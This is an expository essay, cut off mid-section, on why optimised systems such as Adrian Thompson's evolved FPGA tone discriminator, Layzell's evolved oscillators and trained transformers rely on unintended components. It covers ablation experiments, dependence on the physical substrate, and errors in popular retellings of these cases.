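# Why learned systems use components that engineers would not design, and what this means for trusting and auditing them

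## How a searched-for system differs from a designed one

An engineer who designs a machine decides what each part is for before building it. In evolutionary algorithms and neural-network training, someone instead defines a score, and a procedure called an *optimiser* changes the system step by step, keeping whatever raises the score. The resulting systems often work very well, and they can contain *unintended components*, which are parts, properties or signals that the system's performance depends on although no designer gave them that role. Researchers have found such components in electronic circuits and in the neural networks behind language models. They matter to anyone who has to trust or inspect these systems, because inspectors ordinarily ask what each part of a machine is for and then check that it does that job.

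### Design by decomposition

In principle an engineer could design a circuit by reckoning with all of its physics at once. That would mean writing coupled differential equations for every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon, and keeping all of them in view throughout the work, as Thompson, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, points out. Nobody can do this. Thompson, who bred circuits by artificial evolution at the University of Sussex in the 1990s, describes what engineers do instead:

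1. They break the system into smaller parts that they can understand one at a time.
2. They restrict how the parts interact, so that they can understand the interactions too.
3. They repeat both steps at higher levels, so that a finished group of parts becomes a single part of something larger.

Each level comes with an *abstraction*, a simplified description that ignores some of the system's real behaviour. A digital designer treats a transistor as a switch that is either on or off, although a real transistor passes through every voltage in between. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) explains that engineers must prevent whatever the abstraction leaves out from influencing the finished circuit. They make the on/off description true of the chip by keeping transistors firmly on or off except during brief moments of switching, and typically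 by using a global clock to keep one part of the circuit from acting on another until the voltages have settled.

Decomposition also gives every part a stated purpose, because someone decides what the part is for before it is built. Designed systems still have accidental couplings between their parts, but an engineer who finds one can compare it with the specification and call it a fault. An optimiser produces a system that scores well, but no specification of its parts.

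### Two optimisers

A *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of candidate designs, each written as a string of symbols. It scores them all, copies the better ones more often, and makes random changes, called mutations, in the copies. Many versions also splice together pieces of two parents, which is called crossover. In a toy example, four bits encode two numbers from 0 to 3, and the score rises as their sum gets closer to 3. The starting strings 0000, 0001, 0100 and 1111 have sums of 0, 1, 1 and 6, so the middle two survive. The algorithm then flips one random bit in a copy of each. If 0001 becomes 0011 (0 and 3) and 0100 becomes 0110 (1 and 2), both new strings have a perfect score. Thompson's run worked the same way on a larger scale, with 50 strings of 1,800 bits and an average of 2.7 mutations in each new string.

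*Gradient descent* is the usual optimiser for neural networks. A network consists of many simple units, called neurons, joined by adjustable numbers called weights. A *loss* measures how wrong the network's output is. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

An engineer who needed a network to output 3 would use one weight and set it to 3. Suppose instead that training adjusts two weights, *a* and *b*, whose sum is the output. Let the loss be (*a* + *b* − 3)², so its slope with respect to either weight is 2(*a* + *b* − 3). If both weights start at 0, the slope is −6, and a downhill step of one-tenth of the slope moves both to 0.6 and reduces the loss from 9 to 3.24. The next step moves both to 0.96 and reduces the loss to about 1.17, and further steps bring both as close as we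 like to 1.5. Because the two weights always change by the same amount, starting from *a* = 4 and *b* = −3 leads instead toward *a* = 5 and *b* = −2, where the loss is also zero.

The two procedures differ considerably in detail, but *Circuit design in biology and machine learning* (Frank, 2025) gives a description that covers both, as well as natural selection. In this description, credit for performance feeds back to the components, and update rules reshape the circuit.

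### What gradient descent trains: the transformer

Most current language models are *transformers*. The model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). This vector is the start of the *residual stream*, a running vector at each token's position that every layer reads from and adds to. In each layer, *attention heads* bring in information from other positions in the text, and then neurons work on each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple function (one common choice replaces negative values with zero), and adds a multiple of a fixed vector back to the stream.

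Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the whole layer as a sum:

*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(*h*ₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(*h*′ₗ)

Here *h*ₗ is the stream after layer *l*, Attn is the contribution of the attention heads, MLP is the contribution of the neurons, and *h*′ₗ is the stream after the attention contribution is added. The final stream therefore equals the starting vector plus everything the layers added. A final matrix, the *unembedding*, turns the stream at a given position into one score, called a *logit*, for each possible next token. A higher logit makes a token more likely.

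The equation omits *layer normalisation*, which rescales the vector to a standard size before a layer uses the stream and again before the unembedding. Barez and colleagues leave it out for simplicity because, for any fixed input, it is close to multiplying by a single number, along with some fixed adjustments that neighbouring weights can absorb. That is reasonable for most purposes, but the number depends on everything the layers have added, so the sum is itself an abstraction.

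### Why a good score leaves the inside open

The main argument for expecting unintended components is short.

1. An optimiser keeps or rejects a change according to measured behaviour alone.
2. Many different internal arrangements produce the same measured behaviour.
3. Nothing in the score favours the arrangements that people can follow.

So an optimiser may deliver a system that relies on its parts in ways no engineer would have chosen.

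Premise 1 nearly describes the method. Thompson's algorithm evaluated circuits on their overall behaviour "and on no other criterion". Barez and colleagues make the same point about neural networks when they write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

The toy examples support premise 2, since 0011 and 0110 score the same, as do all pairs of weights that add up to 3. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) now provides direct evidence from real networks. It trained 30 small networks to report whether the number of ones so far in a sequence was odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. It then looked for the smallest set of internal units that carried the answer, by copying in those units' values from a run on a different input and checking whether the output followed the copied values more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two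 units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. With a threshold of 95%, language models with the same architecture and training recipe but different random seeds needed two attention heads in some cases and three in others. These differences are modest, but accuracy did not reveal them.

Premise 3 needs qualifying, because people can write a preference for economy into the score. In one of Frank's examples, a formula predicts a signal from the state of a network of 20 randomly connected nodes. When the score included a small penalty on the size of the formula's coefficients, the fitted formula used only 7 nodes. Without the penalty, it used all 20 and predicted almost perfectly.

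The search process also has biases. Thompson and colleagues argue that, under certain conditions, a genetic algorithm drifts towards designs that single mutations do little harm to, even though this was not a goal. For some settings, they found that evolved designs were on average 10% less sensitive to mutation than equally good designs found by exhaustive search. The way the strings encode a design also affects the result. Thompson calls the lack of modular structure in the evolved circuit "unsurprising", because nothing in the encoding favoured modules. Some bias therefore always influences which of the equally high-scoring designs a search finds, and there is no general reason for it to favour designs that are easy to understand.

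There is also no general reason why training should select against clarity, so the argument establishes that unintended components are possible, but not that they are common. In the two-weight network, the strange solution of 5 and −2 came from a strange starting point; if training always starts near zero, it always ends near 1.5 and 1.5. The evidence on how often real training ends somewhere strange is mixed. Barez and colleagues find support for the view that separately trained models arrive at similar algorithms, with the same attention patterns and circuits recurring across models. They find less support for the stronger view that the internal representations also converge. Cammarata, whom *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) cites, has suggested that networks are easier to understand than people first thought.

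*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw pictures by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked. Another was trained by gradient descent to draw the same skull. In networks this simple, every neuron's activity can be drawn as an image, so their insides can be compared directly. The trained network had split single features into disconnected pieces and tangled unrelated ones together, while the bred network was largely free of these problems. The same output can therefore come from an orderly or a disorderly network, and a search can find either. Kumar and colleagues do not attribute the difference to gradient descent itself. They expect evolution to produce similar tangles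 when it selects for a single fixed target, which Picbreeder's visitors did not do. The comparison covers only one toy domain, and how far it applies to large models is a guess.

### Four kinds of part that can look useless

A searched-for system has no specification, so people learn what its parts do by experiment. The basic experiment is *ablation*, which means removing a part, or fixing it at a constant value, to see what changes. In neural networks, people usually replace a part's value with zero, its average, or its value on another input, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026). Thompson fixed the cells of a chip at 0 or 1 and called it clamping.

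A part may be useful even if ablating it changes nothing or it has no visible connection to the output. At least four different situations look like this.

**The part may be truly idle.** *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes an image-recognition transformer whose last layer can be removed without affecting accuracy. An ordinary score doesn't penalise unused parts, so optimising for it creates no pressure to remove them. Idle neurons also tend to stay idle. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) explains that if a neuron's output is zero on all the training data, the weights leading into it receive corrections of zero or nearly zero, so the neuron rarely recovers. It is hard to prove that a neuron is idle, however. Many neurons in language models never became active on the large and varied collection of text used in *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), but some may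 respond to patterns too rare to appear in it.

**A component may have been useful only during the search.** The standard example is from genetic programming, which evolves computer programs. Evolved programs accumulate *introns*, instructions that have no effect on the result, such as one that stores a number nothing else uses. Introns can be removed from the finished program without changing its result. But *An Analysis of the Influence of Non-effective Instructions in Linear Genetic Programming* (Sotto, Rothlauf and colleagues, 2022) found that the search performed significantly better when mutations could change introns as well as working instructions. The paper tested four explanations. Introns did store old material that could become active again, and they could make the population more diverse, but neither effect improved the search. Introns helped because they gave programs material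 to grow with and made more mutations *neutral*, meaning that they left the score unchanged.

A change with no effect on the score can still help the search. In a simple example from Thompson and colleagues, two bits score 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise. Mutating 00 to 01 leaves the score at 0, but 11 is then one mutation away instead of two. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017), Langdon recounts an older theory that introns protect working code by giving crossover somewhere else to cut.

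A trained neural network can also contain many weights that it seems not to need. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports an image classifier that scored 84.87% with all its weights and 84.74% after 70% of them were removed and the rest were retrained from their original starting values. With 90% removed, it scored 83.72% when retrained from the original values, but only 80.92% when retrained from new random ones. But the full network had to be trained first to find out which weights to keep, and *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) notes that a network cut down before any training is often hard to train.

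A component may contribute a lot to an intact model even if ablating it changes little, because another component can compensate. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer of a language model in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), another layer compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found the same with single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, although the compensation was usually incomplete and on some prompts excessive.

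**A component may affect the system by a route that the abstraction leaves out.** Some cells on Thompson's chip had no wired path to the output, so according to the circuit diagram they could not affect it. But the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a constant value.

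## The evolved circuit that needed unconnected cells

Thompson's circuit distinguishes a low tone from a high one. When he evolved it in the mid-1990s, he could say little about how it worked or why it needed its unconnected cells. In 1999 he and a colleague, Paul Layzell, published a much closer analysis that explained what those cells did. The main remaining puzzle was a different part of the circuit.

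### A timing task without a clock

Thompson used a *field-programmable gate array*, or FPGA, a chip whose circuit a user can change by loading a string of bits into its memory. His chip, the Xilinx XC6216, had 4,096 cells in a 64 by 64 square, and he confined the evolving circuit to a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell could exchange signals only with its four neighbours. A function unit in each cell combined up to three incoming signals into one output, for example by the rule "1 if both inputs are 1". On each side, the cell sent out either this output or a signal that had arrived on another side. A cell could therefore pass a neighbour's signal straight across while computing something unrelated.

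Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so 1,800 bits configured the whole corner. Each of the chip's internal connections ran in only one direction, so no string of bits could damage the hardware by joining two outputs. The search could therefore try any string, including ones that created feedback loops a digital designer must avoid.

The input was a square wave, a voltage that switches between low and high, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz (1,000 or 10,000 cycles a second). The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. Davidson (1997) explains in *Creatures from primordial silicon* that a designer with a clock could easily tell the tones apart by counting clock ticks between one peak of the wave and the next, since there would be ten times as many for the slower tone. Thompson supplied no clock or external timing parts. A simple clock can be made from a ring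 of cells that pass a change round and round, but Thompson estimated that this would take far more than 100 cells.

The task was hard because a cell passes a signal on within a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, hundreds of thousands of times longer. In *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, Taubes (1998) compares it to telling a year from a decade with only the second hand of a watch, and without counting. Many people told Thompson that it could not work.

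### What the score rewarded

The algorithm was the one described in the previous section. To score a string, the computer reset the chip, loaded the string, and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone, in a random order and without gaps. A small circuit called an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. If *i* is the integrator's reading for one burst, then

score = *c* × | *k*₁ × (sum of *i* over the 1 kHz bursts) − *k*₂ × (sum of *i* over the 10 kHz bursts) |

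where *c* is a constant. The score is high when the average output voltage differs a lot between the tones. Because of the absolute value, it makes no difference which tone gets the higher voltage.

The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ differ by less than 1%, but the difference was necessary. A circuit that merely copies its input to its output is useless here and should score zero, since both square waves are high for half of the time. The integrator, however, responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so when *k*₁ equalled *k*₂, copying circuits scored slightly above zero and the search got stuck on them. Thompson chose the constants so that copying scored zero. He had also tried a cruder score, which recorded only whether the output was above or below the voltage that counts as a logical 1. Those runs failed because a search that proceeds by small steps needs a score that reflects small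 improvements.

Each evaluation took five seconds, so evaluating 50 strings per generation for 5,000 generations took about two weeks. The whole run took two to three weeks.

### Five thousand generations

An oscilloscope on the output pin showed what the best circuit in the population was doing at each stage.

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| First | constant 5 V | constant 5 V |
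| 220 | roughly a copy of the input | roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | high, with occasional drops | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | almost perfectly steady 5 V | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | mostly high, with strange waveforms | mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | steady 0 V | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | steady 0 V, apart from rare spikes | steady 5 V, apart from rare spikes |
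| 4,100 | steady 0 V | steady 5 V |

The best circuit of the first generation could not do the task at all and scored highest only because of measurement noise. Nothing visible changed after generation 4,100, and Thompson more or less arbitrarily chose the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one.

Between generations 1,100 and 1,400, the population lost a nearly perfect response to one tone. An engineer would have kept that response and worked on the other. The circuit of generation 1,100 copied the other tone's square wave, which averages about 2.5 volts, so its average outputs for the two tones differed by about 2.5 volts, only half of what was possible. A circuit with ugly waveforms and a bigger difference scored better because the formula didn't reward neatness. The formula used the absolute value of the difference, so the two outputs could also swap places, and they did at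 some point before generation 2,800. Thompson thinks it generally wise to leave such freedom in a score, since a problem with more solutions is easier to solve.

The waveforms from intermediate generations gave an early hint of how the circuit worked. At generation 220, the output wobbled faster than the chip could switch between 0 and 1, at a voltage slightly below the proper level for a 1. Thompson wrote that the waveforms of generation 2,550 would look "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. A logic gate is a strong amplifier made of a few transistors, and when gates feed back into one another without a clock, they may not settle fully on or fully off.

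A companion paper, Harvey and Thompson's *Through the labyrinth evolution finds a way* (1997), examines the bit strings from the same run. The 50 strings were closely similar to one another, and they stayed similar as the population moved a long way through the space of possible strings. Thompson adds that they had become similar before the scores began to rise. The run was therefore more like one design wandering through that space than a contest between 50 different designs. Harvey and Thompson suggest that neutral mutations, which let the design wander without getting worse, may have been crucial.

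### Finding the cells that mattered

Thompson first looked for the working parts by tracing every route through wires and function units that could end at the output. He deleted everything else from the diagram. To avoid deleting too much, he counted a signal entering a function unit as a possible influence even when the unit's rule ignored it, because nobody knew exactly how such units behave inside feedback loops. About half of the cells and wires remained.

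Then he tested the cells themselves, using a program that worked as follows:

1. Choose a cell at random and fix the output of its function unit at 0 or 1, also chosen at random.
2. Measure the circuit's score.
3. If the score has fallen, release the cell. Otherwise leave it fixed.
4. Repeat, with all the earlier harmless clamps still in place.

Because the clamps accumulate, the search can detect cells able to substitute for each other, which testing one cell at a time would miss. Once the first is clamped, the second becomes necessary, so the program unclamps the second.

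Small losses also added up. Thompson made these measurements longer than the ones used during evolution to catch such losses, but some cells in the top left corner contributed so little that the effect of clamping any one of them could not be distinguished from noise. The program clamped them one after another until the combined damage was obvious. If ten cells each contribute 0.1% of the score and the noise is 0.5%, for example, each clamp looks harmless, but together they lower the score by 1%. For these cells Thompson ran the program several times and then decided by hand, watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time to see whether a new clamp had introduced an occasional spike.

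Thompson could hold 68 of the 100 cells at constant values all at once without harming the circuit. That left 32 that he could not hold constant without harming it. He told Taubes that a human designer would have needed 10 to 100 times as many logic elements, or else a clock. Nobody tested this by giving engineers the same 100 cells, and Thompson concedes in his paper that claims of this sort are "always open to attack from genius designers".

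Some of the 32 cells were the unconnected ones he had already deleted when he traced the wires. They are known as the "grey cells" because he shaded them grey on his diagram.

The harm from clamping a grey cell depended on which cell it was. The effect was small in the top left corner, where clamping either added stray pulses to the output or slightly delayed its response to a change of tone. At the bottom right, two signals in active use crossed a grey cell on their way elsewhere, but the cell's own function unit fed nothing. The circuit still failed badly when Thompson clamped only that function unit and left the two signals alone.

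He did not yet know why, but he thought the grey cells probably affected their immediate neighbours, perhaps through the shared power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. In electromagnetic coupling, a changing voltage in one conductor disturbs another nearby.

The wiring diagram therefore included cells that did nothing and left out cells that the circuit needed. Tracing the wiring more carefully would have fixed only the first kind of error.

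### Temperature and place

A circuit that relies on the physics of its chip should be sensitive to anything that changes the physics. Thompson tested this with heat. During evolution, the chip's case had been at 31.2 °C, give or take 5 degrees. At that temperature, he tested the circuit on a range of tones that hadn't been used during evolution. The output stayed at 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and at 0 below 1.6 kHz. In between, it flickered, spending more time at 0 as the tone got lower. Both training tones were well outside that range.

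He then warmed the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Heat and cold moved the flickering zone in opposite directions, each time far enough to reach one of the training tones. For a small fraction of the time, the hot chip's output for 10 kHz dropped to 0 and the cold chip's output for 1 kHz jumped to 5 volts. The circuit had worked perfectly over the 10-degree range in which it evolved, and Thompson did not think one could reasonably expect more. It could measure time only by the speed of its own components, which changes with temperature. An ordinary digital chip, by contrast, works unchanged up to its limits and then breaks down abruptly.

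Thompson next loaded the final population onto a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best in the original region lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region without further evolution, and after another 100 generations the population had regained perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original region, the new best circuit got worse and another member worked perfectly.

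So the circuit depended on its particular patch of silicon, but this dependence was fairly easy to overcome, because closely related strings suited different patches and a population already contained some of them. Thompson and Layzell later found that the circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same type.

Modern chips vary in the same way. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) loaded one hand-made oscillator onto four FPGAs of the same model, in the same room. The frequencies ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. A clocked design can ignore such differences because it leaves time for the slowest cell. Thompson's circuit had no such margin, and he proposed making evolved circuits more robust by evolving them on about ten chips at once. Some later circuits, such as the one Bird and Layzell describe in *The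 Evolved Radio and its Implications*, depended on things outside the chip.

For a long time hardly anyone could repeat the experiment. Xilinx had published what each configuration bit of Thompson's chip did, but it discontinued the series, and other manufacturers kept their formats secret. Whitley and colleagues blame this for halting such work on FPGAs. Experiments became possible again when outsiders worked out the format of another chip, the Lattice iCE40. In *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) repeated Thompson's experiment on this chip and again evolved a circuit that distinguished the two tones, so the result does not depend on the 1990s chip that Thompson used.

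### What Thompson and Layzell worked out

In the late 1990s Thompson and Layzell tried to learn how the original circuit worked. To measure an internal signal, they had to route it to a pin at the edge of the chip, and the extra connection sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or destroyed it.

They first assumed that every cell was acting as an ordinary logic gate, though they knew this was partly false. This let them draw the 32 cells as a logic diagram with three parts. Parts A and B contained feedback loops. Part C was another loop and supplied the circuit's output.

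The diagram proved useful because a single input can fix the output of some common gates. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so any feedback loop running through the other input is cut. An OR gate cuts a loop in the same way when one of its inputs is 1, because its output is then always 1. In the evolved circuit, a high voltage at the input forces some gates to fixed values, and these force others until every loop in parts A and B is cut. All the gates in those parts are fixed within 20 nanoseconds and stay fixed until the input falls.

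Part C is built around a switch that selects one of two signals. While part B is fixed, the switch connects C's output back to its input through an even number of inversions, which cancel out, so the signal keeps its value. In principle a disturbance could travel around this loop, taking about 9 nanoseconds per trip, but the loop is most stable when its value stays constant.

If the logic diagram is right, nothing happens in the circuit while the input is high. Thompson and Layzell found that the output changed only when the input fell, yet it reached the correct value within 200 nanoseconds of the fall. The circuit did not need a continuous tone. After a single high pulse of 50 microseconds (half a cycle of the 10 kHz tone), the output went high and stayed there through any number of further short pulses. A single pulse of 500 microseconds (half a cycle of the 1 kHz tone) sent it low again.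 The length of the low stretches made no difference, provided the input was low for at least 200 nanoseconds on either side of the pulse.

The circuit was therefore measuring the length of a pulse, although nothing in it seemed to move while the pulse lasted. Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity in several ways:

- They monitored the chip's power consumption, which rises when voltages inside it change. During a pulse it fell back to the resting level.
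- They brought out internal signals one at a time. They managed to observe at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still working correctly, and saw no activity during the pulse.
- They worried about pulses too brief to survive the trip to a pin, so they built a fast detector out of two spare cells. It caught nothing in any of the loops.

They also tried to reproduce the circuit elsewhere. They simulated it digitally with many different delays and stray capacitances, but the simulation never told the tones apart, though the simulated circuit also went still within a few tens of nanoseconds. They then built a copy from separate small chips with similar relative delays, and it failed too. The circuit measured the pulse using some property of the FPGA that was missing from both the logic diagram and the simulation.

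They found a further clue in the evolutionary record when they went back to the first circuit in the run that had responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. The circuit it descended from always oscillated at the lower rate. Yet the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed only details such as where a cell picked up an input that it did not use. A digital designer would expect these changes to have no effect, but on the physical chip they turned a circuit that could not distinguish two tones into one that could.

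The final circuit works on the same principle. When the input falls, it releases part A, which begins to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on the length of the pulse that just ended. During about the first 100 nanoseconds, parts B and C turn this difference into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell understood this stage well and could reproduce it in a simulation.

It also accounts for the grey cells. The signals from A to B and C must arrive at the right moments, and every grey cell either lies next to the route of these signals or forms part of it. When Thompson and Layzell altered the delays along the route in their simulation, the result resembled the effect of interfering with the grey cells on the chip. The grey cells fine-tune the delays, but this does not settle which of the physical couplings that Thompson first suggested does the tuning.

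Thompson and Layzell could not explain a central part of how the circuit works. Part A starts off differently after a short pulse than after a long one, so something in the chip must differ between the ends of the two pulses. They ruled out circulating signals, gates lingering between 0 and 1, and the chip warming itself up. Their best guess was that a stray capacitance, a place where the chip unintentionally stores a little charge, slowly fills or drains during the pulse, but they did not find it.

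### A useful conclusion from an incomplete explanation

Evolution tested each candidate for only five seconds, so someone who wanted to use this circuit in a product would worry about how it behaves over months. Conditions may change as the chip heats up and ages. The circuit may also have a fault in its own dynamics, because even simple systems with feedback can run regularly for a long time and then switch to some other behaviour with no outside cause. A five-second test would hardly ever reveal such a fault.

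The analysis also addresses the second worry, that the circuit might misbehave in the long term. During the high half of every cycle of either tone, the loops in A and B are cut and all their gates return to the same fixed values, while C does not change. This happens at least a thousand times a second, so a pattern of activity that needed many cycles to build up would be wiped out before it could develop. Thompson and Layzell therefore concluded that such misbehaviour is highly unlikely, even though they did not know how the circuit measures time.

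The argument has a gap, though, because the reset cannot be complete. The circuit works only if some physical trace of the pulse's length survives the reset, and such traces might conceivably add up over many resets. The experiments with single pulses make this less of a concern. One long pulse was enough to switch the output after a series of short ones, which suggests that the trace reflects mainly the latest pulse. The argument also assumes that the input keeps going high, and it does not rule out failures from heat or ageing. The temperature tests had already shown real limits. Within those bounds the argument is good, and it gives a prospective user evidence about the circuit's long-run behaviour that five-second tests could not provide, however many were run.

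### The story as people usually tell it

In the popular version, told in Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), the chip used 37 of its 100 logic gates, and nobody knew how it worked. Five of the 37 were disconnected from the rest, but when Thompson disabled any one of them, the chip could no longer tell the tones apart.

The figure of 37 cells is wrong. It probably comes from Davidson, who wrote that 32 cells were essential and that "a further five" had no route to the output. But Thompson's 32 are all the cells he could not hold constant, including the unconnected ones, which he shaded grey on a drawing without giving a count in his text. Taubes, who visited Thompson's laboratory, correctly reports that the unconnected cells were among the 32 and that the other 68 of the 100 cells could be held constant.

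The claim that each of these cells was vital is also wrong, and it seems to have grown stronger as the story was retold. Davidson wrote that the circuit stopped working when Thompson disconnected "them", while Damn Interesting wrote "any one of them". According to Thompson's paper, clamping one of the grey cells in the top left corner caused stray pulses or a slight delay, and only the cell at the bottom right was indispensable. Two working signals ran through that cell, so it was hardly isolated.

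Retellings also exaggerate the circuit's fragility. Taubes writes that Thompson's evolved circuits in general would not work if the temperature changed by a few degrees, or on another chip. The tone discriminator worked perfectly over a 10-degree range and made occasional errors outside it. When Thompson moved the circuit, it performed worse but did not fail completely.

Nobody understood the circuit in 1997, when Thompson told Davidson, "I don't have the faintest idea how it works". He guessed then that the feedback loops produced delayed copies of the signal, which interfered with the original. By 1999 he and Layzell had shown that the loops are static during the pulse, and had explained most of the rest. The popular claim that nobody understood the circuit was therefore eight years out of date by 2007. Thompson and Layzell could also say what the unconnected cells were for, which the popular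 version treats as the mystery. They could not explain how part A, which is wired up in the ordinary way, comes to start differently after a long pulse.

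## Using the surroundings and the rounding of numbers

Thompson's circuit relied on physical properties of its own chip. An optimiser can also produce a system that relies on equipment elsewhere in the room, or on the way a computer rounds numbers. Even a correct circuit diagram or network equation does not show these dependencies, because it describes the system at a level of abstraction that leaves them out.

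### Oscillators without capacitors

An oscillator is a circuit whose output rises and falls at a regular rate. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast the charge drains away. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator without any. Bird and Layzell report that he used ten transistors and aimed for 25 kHz.

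The transistors plugged into the "evolvable motherboard", a board that Layzell had built for such experiments. It held about 1,500 electronic switches, according to *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003). A genetic algorithm could open and close these switches to connect the components in any combination.

Transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate, so a score that rewards only oscillation gives the search almost nothing to start from. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output signal of any kind, even noise:

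score = *a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − | *f*target − *f* |)  if *f* is above 60 Hz

score = *a*  otherwise

Here *a* and *f* are the output's average strength and average frequency over 20 readings taken 100 microseconds apart. The lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies are *f*min and *f*max, and their ratio rewards a steady signal. The constant *k* scales the frequencies so that 25 kHz counts as 3.

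A steady 25 kHz signal therefore scores 3 points on top of *a*. A signal that varies between 24 and 26 kHz and averages 25 scores 3 × 24/26, or about 2.8. Noise that varies between 1 and 10 kHz and averages 5 scores 3 × 1/10 × 5/25, or 0.06.

Bird and Layzell set the 60 Hz limit because British mains electricity alternates at 50 Hz and leaks into laboratory equipment as hum. Without the limit, a circuit could have earned frequency points by picking up the hum. They had therefore foreseen one way that a signal from the surroundings could be mistaken for a circuit's own oscillation.

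They also guarded against *aliasing*, an error that occurs when an instrument reads a fast wave too infrequently. For example, a wave with 11 cycles per millisecond, read ten times per millisecond, gives exactly the same readings as a wave with one cycle per millisecond. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports that some oscillators evolved on FPGAs appeared to meet their targets because of aliasing, but ran at a multiple of the target frequency. Bird and Layzell avoided the problem by using a converter that turned the output's frequency directly into a voltage.

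Ten of the 20 runs produced a real oscillator, within 1% of the target frequency and with an output of at least 100 millivolts. Like Thompson's circuit, these oscillators depended on their particular parts. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by up to 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance Layzell expected in the circuit did not oscillate.

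### Circuits that amplified radio signals

Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. On an oscilloscope, their outputs measured only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers.

This could happen because the score did not require the circuit itself to produce the oscillation. It rewarded any strong output, which favoured amplifiers, and an amplifier with no proper input amplifies whatever it picks up. The computers' signals also happened to be steady enough over the 2 milliseconds of measurement to earn frequency points.

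The copper tracks on the circuit board served as the radio's aerial. They led to the circuit through an open switch. In a circuit diagram, an open switch means no connection, but this one had a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. Such a high resistance draws almost no current, so it does not drain away a faint signal.

In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near and fell when that person was earthed. This confirms that the circuits were sensitive to outside electrical influences, but it does not show that the signals came from the computers. Bird and Layzell write only that this "seems" to be so, and they do not report a test with the computers switched off.

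Retellings of this case also contain errors. Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) credits a team from Duke University, although Layzell did the work at Sussex. A Duke web server hosts a copy of the paper, which probably explains the mistake.

### An oscilloscope, a soldering iron and the order of switches

In an earlier experiment on the same board, the measuring equipment became part of the circuit. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, tried to evolve a NOT gate, which gives a low output for a high input and a high output for a low one. The search could use two transistors. The score was the total output voltage over 50 low inputs minus the total over 50 high ones, and after about 2,500 generations a circuit reached roughly 95% of the maximum.

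According to its diagram, this circuit should not have worked, because it had no connection to the 0-volt line through which current could return to the supply. The current returned instead through the oscilloscope that Layzell had attached to watch the output. The oscilloscope had a resistance of 10 million ohms, and the circuit stopped working when he unplugged it. Bird and Layzell report that the circuit also worked in a simulation with a resistor in the oscilloscope's place.

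One of the circuit's two transistors looked properly connected, but Layzell could unplug it without any apparent effect on the score. An inspector with only the diagram would have counted this unneeded transistor and missed the oscilloscope, which the circuit did need. The circuit scored almost the same with other transistors, so it did not depend on those particular transistors. When Layzell gave the search all ten transistors and a different way of encoding the connections, it produced a NOT gate that did not need the oscilloscope.

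Some of the later oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. After Layzell loaded the design onto the board again, the circuit ran whether the iron was on or off, but it failed if he set the switches in a different order from the original one. Bird and Layzell suggest that the circuit depended on some starting condition, such as a stored charge, that only one order of switching produced. Unplugging the iron apparently caused a tiny disturbance in the power supply that destroyed this condition. A full description of the circuit therefore has to include the order in which the switches must be set, which a wiring diagram does not record.

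### When small numbers become zero

Software also has a substrate. People describe neural networks with real numbers, which can be arbitrarily small, but a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. The common 32-bit format, float32, uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for a power of two and 23 for the digits. Its smallest ordinary positive number, here called *min*, is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. The next number up is 2⁻¹⁴⁹ larger, so the gap between 0 and *min* is about 8 million times as wide as the gap just above *min*.

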